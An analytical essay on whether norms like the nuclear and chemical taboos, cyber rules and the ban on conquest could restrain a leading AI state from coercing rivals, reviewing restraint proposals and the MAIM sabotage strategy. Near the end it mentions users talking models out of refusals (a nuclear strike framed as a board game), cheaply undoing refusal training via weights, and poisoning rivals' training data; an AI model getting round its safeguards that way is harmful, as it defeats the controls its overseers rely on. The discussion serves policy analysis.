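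The nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations. When the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join it. They argued that it was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years, and that it offered no answer to North Korea's weapons. They are right about the incompatibility, because deterrence depends on threatening to use nuclear weapons, which the treaty forbids. Western critics add that the campaign puts pressure mainly on democracies, where activists can organise, and very little on Moscow or Beijing.

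Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to stigmatise the weapons first, as the land mine ban did without American participation. It may already have had some effect. The G20's Bali declaration rejected nuclear threats in much the same terms as the treaty, although six of the group's members had nuclear weapons and evidently did not think the declaration outlawed their own deterrents. Governments seem willing to condemn nuclear threats in general as long as each can regard its own as something else. The leading state in AI could likewise sign a declaration against coercion without regarding its own conduct as coercion.

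### The position in December 2026

Nuclear arms control has weakened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor, which according to UA.News left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing. Neither change makes nuclear use acceptable, and the taboo developed when the superpowers were testing freely and had no limits on their arsenals. But there is now less of the arms control that Tannenwald credits with marking nuclear weapons out as special.

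The Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy deals more directly with using nuclear weapons. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, previewed the results at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. He wanted "rationally employable, limited options" below the level of an all-out nuclear war, which probably means more types of tactical weapons. He argued that a president would most likely refuse to use the existing strategic options because their consequences would be far out of proportion to the stakes of the war.

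Sechser and Fuhrmann found this weakness in nuclear threats, and Colby hopes to fix it with smaller weapons, because a threat that a president could sensibly carry out is easier to believe. Dulles had the same aim in the 1950s. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who runs US Strategic Command, said that declaratory policy would not change, but they gave little indication of whether the new weapons would be meant for starting a nuclear exchange or only for responding to one.

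Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley objected in a letter of 24 November. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that they asked for a classified briefing and for answers by 15 December. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* quotes their argument that leaders may see low-yield weapons as more "usable". Colby would presumably agree, and say that this is why they deter. The United States kept thousands of tactical weapons through the Cold War and never fired one, so buying more would not end the taboo. But it would remove one practical reason for restraint, and restraint would then depend more on the taboo.

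On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration repeating the sentence from January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no breakthrough on arms control.

Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, published an article in a Moscow law journal. In the extracts in NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026), he wrote that Russia had the right, and sometimes the obligation, to use nuclear weapons. He said that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider using them, but that doing so was not yet directly necessary. Sanders (2026) observes in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed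 Russia's nuclear strike red line* that Medvedev has little direct power and has made such threats several times since 2022, so this one probably did not signal an attack. The threat also did not contradict the Shenzhen declaration, because its sentence on nuclear war rules out fighting one but does not rule out threatening one.

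## Norms on chemical weapons, cyber operations and conquest

States have also tried to outlaw things that have more in common with AI than nuclear weapons do. The ingredients of poison gas come from ordinary factories, and cyber operations are the most likely means of AI coercion. The rule against conquest applies whatever weapon is used, and it also forbids threats of conquest.

### Poison gas

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army yet relied on such shells. The American Legion (2013) explains that this made the ban easy to accept, because nobody thought the weapon important and the delegates wanted the grandiose conference to produce some agreements.

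The ban failed in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and German officials pointed out that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France soon used gas too. By 1918 it had killed about 90,000 people.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argues that the failed ban still mattered. He doubts that the nature of gas explains why people condemn it, since high explosives killed far more soldiers, often just as cruelly. He instead traces the taboo to how people argued about gas, and on his account it owes a good deal to chance. Because governments had already outlawed gas shells, the Ypres attack caused a scandal that new kinds of artillery did not. Campaigners then described gas as a special danger to civilians, although it had mostly killed soldiers. Avoiding gas also became a mark of a "civilised"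 country, which let powerful states look down on weaker ones that wanted a "poor man's bomb".

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them it was a promise not to use gas first, much like the nuclear taboo. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936 despite having joined the protocol. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Deterrence explains much of the European powers' restraint in the Second World War, when they did not use gas on the battlefield, because they could retaliate in kind and Ethiopia and China could not. The ban probably helped by reinforcing many officers' dislike of gas, which left their armies poorly prepared to use it.

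The negotiators of 1925 also found that toxic chemicals have both military and civilian uses, as The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2021) recounts. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and dye makers need phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. A list of forbidden chemicals would either cripple industry or leave gaps. Any rule about AI would face the same difficulty, because AI also has both military and civilian uses.

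Experts at the League of Nations worked out an answer over the following years. The Trench dates the first full version of this "general purpose criterion" to the draft treaty of the 1932–1934 disarmament conference. Under it, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold a tonne of chlorine, even though the same chlorine would be illegal in a bomb.

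This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because it shows that states can condemn a purpose without condemning the material. But inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a site holds, and a thousand tonnes of chlorine at a small waterworks would be suspicious. They would have no such clue with a general-purpose AI system.

### Iraq, Syria and the limits of punishment

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later added nerve agents. In March 1988 its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas, killing as many as 5,000 people. UN investigators had confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians by 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until 1986 and never penalized it for the attacks during the war. Western governments did not want Iran to win, and after Halabja American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame.

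The taboo survived this, although it did not protect the people of Halabja. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes a pattern in which states renewed their commitment after each violation until the ban became customary law, binding even governments that had never signed it. Such declarations are easy to make, but no government used the conference to argue that gas had become acceptable, as Dulles and Eisenhower had argued about nuclear weapons.

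The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, went much further than the protocol. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect members' factories and stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, and by then members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

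Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio programme that interviews Price, describes President Obama's warning to the Syrian government that using chemical weapons would have consequences. Conventional weapons had already killed an estimated 60,000 people in the war without prompting a similar warning, which looks like another example of Tannenwald's permissive effect.

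In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but the British Parliament voted against joining him and Congress was reluctant. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was successful compellence, since an American threat made Syria surrender an arsenal it had denied owning until the year before.

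But Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it held responsible. A year later it bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, after a chemical attack on Douma. When Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that determined who was responsible for such attacks, the members of the OPCW voted to let their own inspectors do so. The inspectors attributed several attacks to Syria's air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. After President Assad fled in December 2024, the OPCW learned that there might be more than a hundred chemical weapons sites, far more than he had declared.

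Inspection achieved more than punishment in Syria. It removed most of the weapons and produced evidence that made Assad's denials hard to believe. The air strikes came late and did not immediately end the chemical attacks. Punishment also depended on politics, since some of the governments that bombed Syria had excused Iraq's chemical attacks when Iraq was fighting their enemy, Iran. The countries that punished Syria were much stronger than it was, but no country would be stronger than the leading state in AI if that state used its lead to coerce a rival.

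### Eleven rules for cyberspace

In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a written code of eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* reports that people now regard them as the most relevant framework. Several norms concern cooperation, such as helping a country under attack and reporting software flaws. Others concern restraint. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its electricity supply, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

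The rule on infrastructure covers only operations that violate a state's obligations under international law, so a government at war could claim that a power grid was a lawful military target, as the coalition treated Iraq's in 1991.

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms on cyber operations. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

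In June 2017 hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and stopped work at ports, factories and hospitals. Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc* puts the damage to businesses worldwide at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya, the attacks on Ukraine's grid and other operations, but none has stood trial.

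The most relevant case for AI coercion is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies say works for China. In February 2024 the agencies warned that the group had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. It has caused no blackout, but the agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied involvement. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made an ambiguous remark about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Most of the Americans present took it as an admission, and as a warning about American support for Taiwan.

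If they understood it correctly, China held some of America's infrastructure at risk and hinted at what it wanted in return. Such a hint is easy to deny. The UN norms do not clearly cover this kind of threat, because until the hackers switch something off, their presence looks much like espionage, which international law largely tolerates. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had done something similar, placing potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

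UN members endorsed the eleven norms again, by consensus, in 2021. According to CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* (March 2026), the gap between what states agree at the UN and what they do in cyberspace had never been wider.

### Why the code did not become a taboo

In *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (2015), the American defence analyst Brian Mazanec compared cyber operations with chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. He concluded that a norm against a new weapon emerges mainly when powerful states think it serves their interests. He added that it helps if campaigners can attach the norm to an older one, or establish it before the weapon is widespread.

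Cyber operations met few of these conditions. China, Russia and the United States each seemed to think they had more to gain from using cyberweapons than from giving them up. States were already using the weapons, so governments could not ban them in advance, as they had banned gas shells in 1899. Mazanec examined six major attacks between 2007 and 2013. He attributed the four on civilian targets to Russia and Iran, and the two on military targets to Israel and the United States. This suggests that the strongest cyber powers did not even share a rule about which targets were acceptable.

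Secrecy makes it hard for states to come to expect restraint from each other in cyber operations. Everyone knew that the United States had not used nuclear weapons in Korea, so other governments could come to rely on its restraint. If a state finds a way into a rival's power grid and decides not to use it, the rival may never know. The kind of tradition T. V. Paul describes is sustained partly by reputation, so it cannot form if other states don't see the restraint.

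Doubts about who was responsible have a similar effect, since other countries can't shame an unknown attacker. This problem has shrunk since Mazanec wrote, as the charges against named Russian officers show. But much of the evidence comes from secret intelligence that governments are reluctant to publish, so a government friendly to the accused can say it is unconvinced.

Dual use also complicates norms on cyberweapons. A security company may test a client's defences with the same tools an attacker would use, and an intruder who broke in to read files may later be able to delete them. Mazanec therefore expected any successful norm to govern the use of cyberweapons rather than their development.

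Finally, cyberattacks have not horrified people. In 2015, Mazanec knew of no deaths from them. Some people have probably died since, for example when criminals shut down hospital computers, but no cyberattack has produced anything like the pictures from Hiroshima or the sick crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. Russian missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply since 2022 than Russian hackers did before then.

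Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, was more hopeful in *The End of Cyber Anarchy* (2021). He argued that norms for cyberspace are developing over decades, as norms usually do, and pointed out that states took about twenty years after Hiroshima to agree on the test ban and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a fair reason not to give up on the eleven norms after one decade. However, the analogy is limited because no state used nuclear weapons in war after August 1945, whereas states have carried out cyberattacks throughout the life of the UN norms.

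Strategic bombing may be a better analogy than chemical weapons. The Hague conference that banned gas shells also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Later attempts to protect cities from bombing failed, and the major air forces on both sides bombed cities in the Second World War. Mazanec concludes that states quickly abandon a young norm when a war gives them a reason to. Bombers offered a way to destroy an enemy's industry from a distance, whereas gas had seldom won battles. A decisive lead in AI looks more like the bomber in this respect, because it would be very valuable to the state that had it.

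In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, separates technologies that cause physical destruction directly, such as nuclear fission, from information technologies such as the internet and automation. Several in the first group have binding treaties, while states have controlled the second through informal cooperation at best. She expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, to follow the second path. Bombing fits her scheme poorly, because aircraft caused plenty of physical destruction and the aviation rules she lists did not stop governments from bombing cities. Her stronger point is that arms control has relied on tests, quantities and uses that other states can observe, and AI offers few of these.

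Mazanec thinks that when a single state dominates a weapon, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, it has unusual influence over whether a norm emerges. He also finds that states with powerful weapons tend to resist norms against those weapons. A government far ahead in AI could therefore do more than any other to establish a norm against coercion, but would have the least interest in doing so.

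### The UN talks in 2026

For years the United States and Russia sponsored rival talks on cyber rules. In 2020 a committee of the General Assembly approved both countries' resolutions on the same day, the American one by 153 votes to 11 and the Russian one by 104 to 50, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures*. The two countries have since merged the talks. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, reports that a UN working group agreed in July 2025, after four years of effort, to create the first permanent UN body on the subject. It is usually called the Global Mechanism.

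The body held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 and immediately divided over whether new rules should be binding. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia and some other countries want a treaty, while most Western states, led by the United States, want the rules to stay voluntary. Mazanec had compared Russia's campaign for a ban on cyberweapons to the Soviet Union's early campaign against nuclear weapons, and suspected that Russia also wanted to restrict what it considered hostile propaganda. Western governments have reason to be suspicious of Russia's motives, but voluntary rules would also leave their own hackers without binding limits.

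*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 92 outside organisations applied to take part in the UN's cyber body in 2026 and 50 were blocked, 43 of them after objections from Russia. A single government can exclude an organisation without giving a reason. The body also decides by consensus, and interface's *From launch to delivery* notes that some governments defend this rule because it gives them something close to a veto.

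The argument moved to the General Assembly's disarmament committee when Russia submitted a draft resolution in favour of a binding treaty. France and Ukraine attacked the draft, and Russia called their accusations baseless. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that, in the same debate, the United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". The Global Mechanism's working groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026 (Global Partners Digital, 2026). After more than two decades of talks, states have a permanent place to discuss cyber rules and eleven voluntary norms.

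### Conquest

For most of history, a state that conquered territory became its lawful owner. Most governments renounced war as a tool of policy in the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact. The 1945 UN Charter went further: Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Unlike the nuclear taboo, the rule explicitly covers threats and applies to any act that amounts to force, whether the attacker uses tanks or software.

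Large-scale conquest became rare after 1945. Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80 percent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30 percent between 1946 and 2000. He counted no major successful conquest after 1976. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), estimated that a typical state had a 1.33 percent chance of losing territory to conquest in any year between 1816 and 1928. After 1948 the chance was 0.17 percent. The amount of land taken each year fell by about 95 percent.

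Zacher, Hathaway and Shapiro give much of the credit to law and norms. *What's the difference?* (2022) summarises a similar argument by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who adds that American enforcement after 1945 helped. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal also attributes the sudden drop in conquest to norms. But nuclear weapons, alliances and trade all changed at about the same time, and land became less important to a country's wealth, so researchers cannot use the numbers to separate these causes. The norm also suited its main sponsor, the United States. *The Return of Conquest?* notes that the country had finished expanding across the continent by the time Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity.

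Dan Altman used more complete data than earlier researchers in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). He found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than those researchers had thought. States now tend to seize a small area quickly, with little bloodshed, and then try to avoid a war over it. Altman gives Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as an example, and thinks China could do the same in the South China Sea.

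Many of the places that states seize have little economic value. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that those who seize them often want to be seen doing it, and that officers hoping for promotion have a particular reason to want this. Whatever the motive, states learned what they could take without provoking a war. A leading AI state might use the same approach, making many demands that are each too small for other countries to risk a confrontation over.

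The norm against conquest also protects borders better than it protects governments. Fazal counts some occupations, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent deaths of states, but points out that borders stayed largely the same because the United States wanted new governments, not land. The UN Charter protects political independence as well as territory, so changing a government by force is also illegal unless an exception applies, but other states have opposed it less consistently than they have opposed seizing territory. A state that could use advanced AI to choose its rival's government would have little need to annex territory.

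### The forgotten half of Article 2(4)

The ban on threats has had much less effect than the ban on force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders and did not find them an illegal threat. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, declined to rule out using force to get Greenland from Denmark. A year later he said he would not use force. European leaders protested, but nobody proposed to penalise the United States for leaving the question open.

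Still, judges can recognise a threat when it is specific enough. In June 2000 the navy of Suriname found an oil rig working under a licence from neighbouring Guyana in waters both countries claimed. It ordered the rig to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences, and the crew left without a shot being fired. In 2007 an international tribunal ruled that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force, although it awarded Guyana no compensation. A norm against AI coercion would have to condemn the same kind of act on a larger scale, where a demand succeeds without any violence.

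The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties goes further, voiding any treaty that one party obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Developing countries wanted this to cover economic and political pressure too, but Western governments resisted, and the conference put the wider idea in a separate, non-binding declaration. A state that coerced a rival by threatening to crash the rival's stock exchange could still argue today that this was pressure and not force.

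Altman's earlier article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory outright, and only 13 in which a public threat persuaded another state to hand it over. States may have done little to develop the part of the norm that covers threats because they have mostly had to deal with seizures. If AI made threats more effective, that part would matter much more.

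Even the better established part of the norm, the ban on conquest, is under strain. In October 2022, 143 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian provinces, and 5 voted against. In February 2026, 107 states supported a Ukrainian resolution on peace, with 12 against and 51 abstaining. Business Online's *US abstains from voting on anti-Russian resolution on Ukraine* (2026) lists the United States, for decades the norm's main sponsor, among the abstainers. The two texts differed, so the drop in votes does not measure support for conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that more governments may be tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other states recognise its ownership.

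### Violation, culprit and victim

The three norms differ most in how easily outsiders can tell that someone has broken them. Chemists can find traces of sarin in soil and blood long after an attack, and a government that annexes a province does so openly. An intruder in a power company's network leaves much weaker evidence of intent, and a private threat backed by AI might leave none.

Conquest is easier to attribute than a chemical or cyber attack, because a conqueror has to hold the land. Russia at first denied that the soldiers in Crimea were its own, but admitted it after annexing the peninsula. In Syria, investigators had to work out who had used chemical weapons, and Russia tried to stop them. Attributing a cyber operation can take months or years. A state that used AI to coerce another would have to tell its target who was making the demand, but other states might not find out.

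Outsiders must also agree on who has been wronged. Iran was plainly the victim of Iraqi gas, but many governments disliked Iran too much to say so. Small land grabs often happen where both sides have a claim, which lets each present itself as the victim. Companies that suffer cyberattacks sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations. A government that gives in to an AI threat might also keep quiet, so that its citizens don't find out and other rivals don't learn that threats work. Kennedy set a precedent for such silence in 1962, when he agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba, on condition that Moscow kept the deal secret. The public did not learn the full story for years.

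## Proposals that a leading AI state restrain itself

When a state gives in to an AI-backed threat and both governments keep quiet about it, other countries do not know there is anything to punish. The leading state would then have to restrain itself, and its rivals would have to believe in advance that it will. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its rivals of this.

One proposal defines "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and describes it as what rivals fear most. Trampling is narrower than AI coercion. If the United States forced China to leave a military alliance, that would be coercion but not trampling, because China's survival would not be threatened. A promise not to trample would therefore still allow a good deal of coercion.

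Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest. A preventive war with a rival of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, so it benefits from making its rivals less afraid. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The proposals are mostly directed at the US government, although private companies are building the most advanced American systems. Rival states may not see much difference between the two. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

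### Why rivals would doubt a promise

The United States would make its promise while it still needed other countries, and would be tempted to break it once it no longer did. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A trillion-dollar penalty is enormous today, but a country whose economy AI had made many times larger might hardly notice it. Other governments' disapproval would also carry less weight. States mostly hold each other to their promises through their later dealings with one another, which a dominant state might not need.

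Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In standard models of signalling, a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. In practice, governments lose elections and officials change their minds. In 1950 Truman's advisers were unwilling to use atomic threats against Moscow, but three years later Eisenhower wanted to treat nuclear weapons like other munitions. Rivals may also suspect that a decisive advantage would make American leaders more aggressive. No official has ever held that much power, so no official's record would show whether that suspicion was right.

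### What a costly promise can show

Scholars of international relations have long argued that a promise is more believable if it costs something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually by making the promise in public. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state would lose reputation worth 20 points if it broke a public pledge not to coerce rivals, and that coercing a rival is worth 5 points to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one. The restrained government would end up 15 points worse off if it broke the pledge, so it keeps it. The aggressive government would end up 80 points better off, so the pledge binds only the government that was already less dangerous.

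The penalty for breaking the pledge would have to be at least 100 to bind both governments. A growing lead in AI would probably lower it. If reputation came to matter so little that the penalty fell to 4, even the restrained government would gain by coercing its rival.

In practice, it is hard to estimate how much a state values its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Takei (2025), whom they cite, is more optimistic, concluding from a survey experiment that the fear of losing reputation can make such promises credible. Patell and Guest also think a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of winning admiration for its prosperity, but they do not expect this to be enough to restrain it.

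Sunk costs, which a state incurs now whatever it does later, would not in this case show that a government is sincere, because an aggressive government has more reason to incur them. Suppose the leading state would lose 30 in a preventive war. To avoid the war, a restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 35, which is the 30 it would lose plus the 5 it could still gain by coercing the rival afterwards. An aggressive government, which would gain more from coercion, would accept up to 130. A restrained government would therefore refuse any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive one.

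Instalment costs have the same weakness. The state pays them in the future, like the upkeep of a military base abroad, whether or not it keeps its promise. An aggressive government would accept them to gain time.

A state pays a reducible cost up front and recovers part of it if it behaves as promised. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce its losses if it goes to war, so building them shows that it is willing to fight. To show restraint, a state would instead need to make a payment that it recovers by keeping the peace. Patell and Guest find this more promising than relying on reputation, because the penalty does not depend on anyone's disapproval. The penalty would still have to outweigh what an aggressive government could gain.

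### Why partial reassurance can be enough

A rival can decide not to attack without being certain that the leading state will restrain itself, because starting a war would also harm the rival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the leading state coerced it and 30 if it fought a preventive war. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance of coercion, so it attacks only if it puts that chance above 30 percent.

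If the rival sees a 40 percent chance that the leader will coerce it, it expects to lose 40 on average by waiting, so it prefers war. If a norm against coercion lowers that estimate to 25 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 25 and war becomes the worse choice. The norm then prevents the war even though the rival still sees a real risk of coercion. A pledge that binds only restrained governments could therefore be worth making, because it would prevent a war if the rival thought an aggressive government was unlikely enough.

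Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample the rival. If the rival put these chances at 70, 70 and 80 percent, it would estimate its overall chance of being trampled at about 39 percent. A norm could change only the last figure, but lowering it to 50 percent would reduce the overall chance to about 25 percent.

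The calculation also shows how changing intentions can undo a promise. Suppose the rival sees a 25 percent chance that the leader's government is aggressive. It then learns of an election with a 10 percent chance of turning a restrained government into an aggressive one. Its estimate rises to 32.5 percent, and it attacks. In Patell and Guest's formula, the rival holds back only while *p* ≤ *c*/*V*, where *p* is the chance that an apparently restrained leader turns aggressive, *c* is the rival's cost of preventive war, and *V* is the rival's loss if the leader tramples it.

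No government could measure these quantities with any confidence. A norm would also not always change a rival's decision. A rival that began at 90 percent and came down to 60 would still attack, and one that began at 20 would not have attacked anyway. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail with a rival that felt sure America would gain a decisive advantage and use it, but they think real governments will be much less certain. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would need reassurance only until then.

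### Removing the option altogether

A state could try to make coercion impossible rather than harmful to its own interests. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design overwhelming weapons, or systems that can but refuse, even when the American government asks. Rivals that were sure of this would not need to fear coercion with weapons designed by those systems.

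Developers do not know how to build such systems reliably. Users have often talked models out of their rules, as Touchent did by presenting a nuclear strike as a move in a board game. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

Even if the refusals were reliable, rivals would have trouble checking them. They would need to examine every advanced system they knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. American companies and officials would be reluctant to allow this because inspectors might learn how to build better AI.

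A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that human engineers turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its restrictions on to the next, but they worry that this would make it harder for developers to correct a system's mistakes, and that someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles permanently.

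### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, since none is likely to be enough alone. The easiest is diplomacy. If American officials emphasise the same peaceful aims for years, rivals learn something about their intentions, and regular meetings let the officials find out whether rivals believe their promises. Officials can also talk about goals that both sides share, such as curing diseases. But promises are easy to make, and present officials can say little about what their successors would do with a decisive advantage.

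Developers could add a rule to their model specifications requiring respect for other countries' sovereignty. The United States has already promised this respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest think the rule would send a useful signal even if American officials could get around it fairly easily. They would strengthen it with public procedures for changing the specification, audits if anyone removed the rule, and limits on who could use a version without it. They admit that these procedures would only slightly hinder a government that wanted to break its promise.

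The president could also appoint officials who have defended other countries' sovereignty throughout their careers. But rivals might not notice these appointments, and could not be sure that the officials would behave the same way once they had far more power.

Congress could demand a larger role before the United States uses force. The Constitution requires Congress's approval to go to war, but presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without asking for it. A new law would help only if its wording covered attacks run by AI. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-run attack, which could involve no soldiers and finish in an hour.

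Secret operations are a larger gap, because a president can limit a report on covert action to a few congressional leaders, or delay it and explain later. Patell and Guest warn that Congress as a whole might never find out, and suggest fixed deadlines and wider notification. To reassure rivals, they also propose tighter oversight of secret programmes for AI-designed weapons, but they concede that announcing it could alarm those rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

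#### Chips held abroad

Their most concrete way to create a large deposit is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States trampled a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. With a cash deposit, Washington could wait until the money was returned and then attack. The chips, however, could stay abroad indefinitely, because American companies could keep using them.

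It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. American politicians would resist sending a large share abroad, while a small share might matter little to a country with a decisive advantage. An aggressive United States could also try to take its chips back by force. But it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Patell and Guest say the idea is far outside current national security policy.

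Another weakness is that threats can be secret, and the host can punish only those it knows about. If Washington threatened a rival privately and the rival gave way without telling anyone, the chips would keep running.

Two even more speculative ideas have a stronger form of this weakness, because a threat that succeeded without a first strike would trigger neither. One is to build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, which would require sensors that neither side could fool. The other is to shut down important American assets automatically, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest compare the shutdown to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

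### Sabotage instead of trust

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They write that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

Hendrycks had already set out an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They would act before the leading state had the means to attack, unlike in nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack.

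Rivals could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a system's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, first by hacking and later with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this danger already exists because AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres stand above ground, where nobody can currently defend them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage it before it opened.

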